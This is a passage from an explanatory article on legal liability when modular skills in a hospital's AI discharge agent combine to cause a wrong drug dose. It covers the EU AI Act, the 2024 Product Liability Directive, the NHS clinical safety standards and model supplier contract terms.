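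Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This wording is broad enough to include a commercial skill. Components published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

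The dosing vendor would therefore have to sign an agreement with the company, but the university would not if its skill has an open licence. *Recital 89*, part of the Act's explanatory text, only encourages developers of openly licensed skills to document their work.

The hospital, as the user of the system, has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and monitor it. If the agent may be dangerous, the hospital has to stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

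### Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

Patients in the EU will seek compensation mainly under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, because the AI Act does not compensate them. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists December 9, 2026, as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, still gave that date in late October.

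The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. But a product whose software is substantially modified counts as a new product entering service. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its software is substantially modified in 2027.

Under the Directive, a patient has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not financial loss alone.

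**Is a skill a product?** Software is a product under the Directive, but information is not. Its explanatory text puts e-books and "mere source code" outside the rules. The script in the dosing skill is fairly clearly software because a computer runs it. A SKILL.md file is harder to classify because it is text, like an e-book, but an agent acts on it. The Directive makes an exception for design files that control machines such as 3D printers, which it counts as products. A court could extend that reasoning to skills or decide that the exception covers only files for making physical objects.

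This uncertainty matters little for a claim against the company, which is liable for defective components within its control. A component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that forms part of the product. The uncertainty matters more if the hospital adds a text-only skill without the company's consent, because the patient could then claim against the skill's author only if the skill is itself a product.

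The company controls a skill if it installs the skill, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else installing or updating it. In the Directive's example, a television is advertised with a video app that the buyer downloads from another firm, and the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker if the app is defective. But a manufacturer does not consent to additions just by making them technically possible, failing to forbid them or recommending certain brands. An open skills folder therefore doesn't make the company responsible for everything a hospital copies into it, but the company probably is responsible for a skill it presents as part of the agent.

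Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. They are not liable if the damage relates to a part that the modification did not affect. This defence would rarely help when skills interact to cause harm, because the new skill is usually part of the cause.

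When deciding whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A kidney-function skill that does not name its formula might therefore be defective even if its arithmetic is correct, because its author could expect somebody to use the result for dosing. But a component's maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the integrator's instructions. If several parties are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and that party can then try to recover a share from the others.

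Legal presumptions would help a patient who cannot explain how twelve skills affected one another. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, and must presume a defect if the company does not. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

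The company cannot remove its liability to the patient by contract, and a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. An instruction to "verify all doses" is therefore weak protection when a skill often gets them wrong.

The European Parliament and Council exempted free and open-source software from product liability rules if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt skill into its agent, the company is liable for the skill's defects and the author is not. But a free skill can still be commercial, for instance if its author takes users' personal data in exchange. A vendor that gives away a skill to attract customers to a paid service probably would not qualify either.

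A hospital that assembles its own agent, like the one in the original example, could be liable as the agent's manufacturer. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, and its explanatory text mentions products made for publicly funded services.

### England's two safety cases

England has a useful way to divide the safety work between a supplier and a hospital. Two NHS standards apply to health IT systems:

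| Standard | Who has to follow it | What its safety case covers |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | The manufacturer | Risks in the product itself |
| DCB0160 | The organisation that puts it into use | Risks from using the product in that organisation |

Each standard requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case report, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The manufacturer passes its report to the hospital, which builds on it. A hospital that assembles its own agent has to do the manufacturer's work as well as its own.

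For the discharge agent, the company's safety case should specify the kidney-function formula that the dosing skill needs. The hospital's safety case should establish which formula its laboratory uses and whether a pharmacist is available to check drafts on Sundays.

Two safety cases can still leave a gap, because the company may assume that hospitals use only the skills it supplied, while the hospital assumes that the company tested the agent with any skill the agent's folder accepts. The two safety officers should compare their assumptions before release and after every skill change. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so the officers should also check which versions are in force.

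The standards do not determine who compensates a patient. The new EU Directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products.

### Should the integrator answer for everything?

A simple rule would hold the integrator responsible for every skill in its agent. The European Parliament and Council came close to this rule for compensation by making the manufacturer of a finished product liable for defects in any component under the manufacturer's control. The patient then has one obvious party to claim against, and that party chose the skills and could have tested them together.

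In October 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, made a similar argument about AI companies in general. She compared them to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This rule is weak because the integrator can't find every fault. A small company cannot inspect how a model developer trained its model, and a vendor that never has to pay has less reason to report problems. A supporter could reply that the company can refuse skills from uncooperative authors and insure against the remaining risk.

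Another view is that each party should be responsible for what it could have changed. Article 25 works partly this way, as do the Directive's rules on updates and modifications. This approach is fairer to an integrator whose customer adds a dangerous skill. But in an interaction failure, several parties had some control. The university could have labelled its result, the vendor could have checked the label, and the company could have tested the pair, but a patient should not have to wait years while they argue about their shares.

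Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, has argued for new European liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed him about the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialists and Greens want a new law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari says the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Act regulates suppliers but does not settle who compensates a harmed patient.

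Registries and developers of high-risk skills could also have duties. In their study of public healthcare skills, Xu and colleagues recommend that each skill carry its review status, origin, version history and limits on use. They do not say who should be legally required to provide this information, but developers and registries are in the best position to do so. A registry could also warn every user of a faulty skill on the same day, which no single hospital can do.

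The main objection to placing heavy duties on skill authors is that many are unpaid and might stop sharing their work. Few would be likely to recover the cost from their users, since the most popular healthcare skill in the same study had only 230 installations, compared with 6,100 for the most popular skill on the whole platform. Enforcement would also be difficult, because about 62% of the healthcare skills gave no clear sign of which country they were for, and a regulator may be unable to find an anonymous author.

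A registry is easier to find, but current EU law may not cover it. Under the Directive, a distributor can become liable if it fails to identify a responsible party in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a patient's request. A similar rule for online platforms applies only to those where consumers can buy from traders. A registry that lists free skills for developers would probably fall outside both rules.

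The best arrangement is probably for the integrator to compensate the patient for any failure involving skills it chose or approved, then recover money from others according to how much control each had. Registries that list skills for clinical use should keep a contact for each author, preserve old versions and pass on safety warnings. Unpaid authors should describe their skills honestly and disclose known faults, but they should not have to cover the losses of every hospital that downloads their work. If an author is anonymous, the integrator should either reject the skill or keep its own copy and maintain it as if its own staff had written it.

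### One wrong dose, three versions

Suppose the company first sells the agent in the EU in January 2027, and the 82-year-old woman has a serious bleed after taking the doubled dose. Who is responsible depends on how the two skills came to be combined.

| What happened | Who probably has to compensate the patient | Who else may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital added the dosing skill. | The hospital | The dosing vendor, and perhaps the company |
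| The dosing vendor updated its skill silently. | The company | The dosing vendor |
| The company approved the pair. | The company | Probably neither skill author |

The company sold an agent that estimated kidney function and wrote letters. The hospital then installed the vendor's dosing skill without the company's consent. The skill changed the agent's purpose and created a new danger, so installing it was probably a substantial modification, which would make the hospital liable as the manufacturer. The hospital could argue that it never put a new product on the market or into service, but this looks weak because the Directive treats a substantial software change as a new product entering service.

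The company would argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The patient could reply that the agent was unsafe from the start, because it passed kidney values to any new skill without naming the formula used to calculate them. The vendor may be liable if its skill should have rejected a value with no formula attached.

**The vendor updated the skill silently.** The company chose the original dosing skill, which calculated kidney function itself with the correct formula. A new version used the figure from the university's skill instead, and the company's harness installed the update automatically. The company probably consented to updates by setting the agent to accept them, so it can't defend itself by saying the defect arose after the sale.

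The company could try to recover the money from the vendor. If an unpaid volunteer had written the skill and released it as open source, the company would probably bear the whole cost. Pinning the skill would have prevented the injury and the claim. If the hospital had removed the pin against the company's instructions, more of the responsibility would fall on the hospital.

**The company approved the pair.** The company tested both skills and wrote the contract between them, but forgot to specify a formula. This is the clearest of the three cases. The university and the vendor can argue that the fault lies in the company's design. The Directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would not help the company, because pharmacists have long known that the two formulas can give different doses. If the hospital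 had assembled the agent itself, it would be in the company's position.

In all three versions, the doctor and pharmacist missed the error. This does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the patient, but the patient may also have a negligence claim against the hospital or its staff under national law. A court might then ask whether a competent pharmacist would have recalculated the kidney value for a small, elderly patient on a blood thinner.

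### What to put in the contract

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing information, which a contract with each commercial supplier can require. The company's contract with the dosing vendor might include these terms:

| Subject | Possible term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, with a list of every changed file and rule. It may give shorter notice for an urgent safety fix, but the company still decides when to install it. | A silent update |
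| Fault reporting | Each side reports a possible cause of serious harm within 24 hours, even if it is unsure whose skill is responsible. | Each party waiting for another to investigate |
| Version support | The vendor supports each old version, including security fixes, for 12 months after replacing it. | A rushed update because the tested version has lost support |
| Access to records | Both sides keep test results, versions and relevant logs, and share them after an incident. | A dispute that nobody can resolve |
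| Interaction failures | Both sides help to investigate, and the contract sets out how they divide the cost. | A deadlock when both skills met their descriptions |

ISO 13485 already requires a device maker to obtain, where applicable, a supplier's written agreement to notify it of relevant changes before making them. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for suppliers of high-risk AI systems, which could help small companies that cannot negotiate with a large model developer. The device maker also needs a matching contract with the hospital that forbids unapproved skills and gives both parties access to the logs.

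The parties should agree on how long to keep records. The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a patient generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. The outer limit is usually ten years from the product's release, or 25 years for an injury that is slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after seven months could have no evidence to defend itself or to recover money from a vendor. Ten years is a sensible starting point for the records needed to reconstruct a dose, if privacy law allows it.

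A contract can divide the cost between companies but cannot limit the patient's claim. The Directive also lets a small software company and an integrator agree that the integrator will not seek repayment from the company. A three-person vendor may insist on this, since one serious injury could bankrupt it. The integrator should then make sure its own insurance covers the vendor's mistakes.

A free skill's author usually has no contract with its users. The integrator could pay the author for support, but payment might make the supply commercial and end the author's exemption from liability. An author may sensibly refuse for that reason, in which case the integrator has to maintain the skill itself or leave it out.
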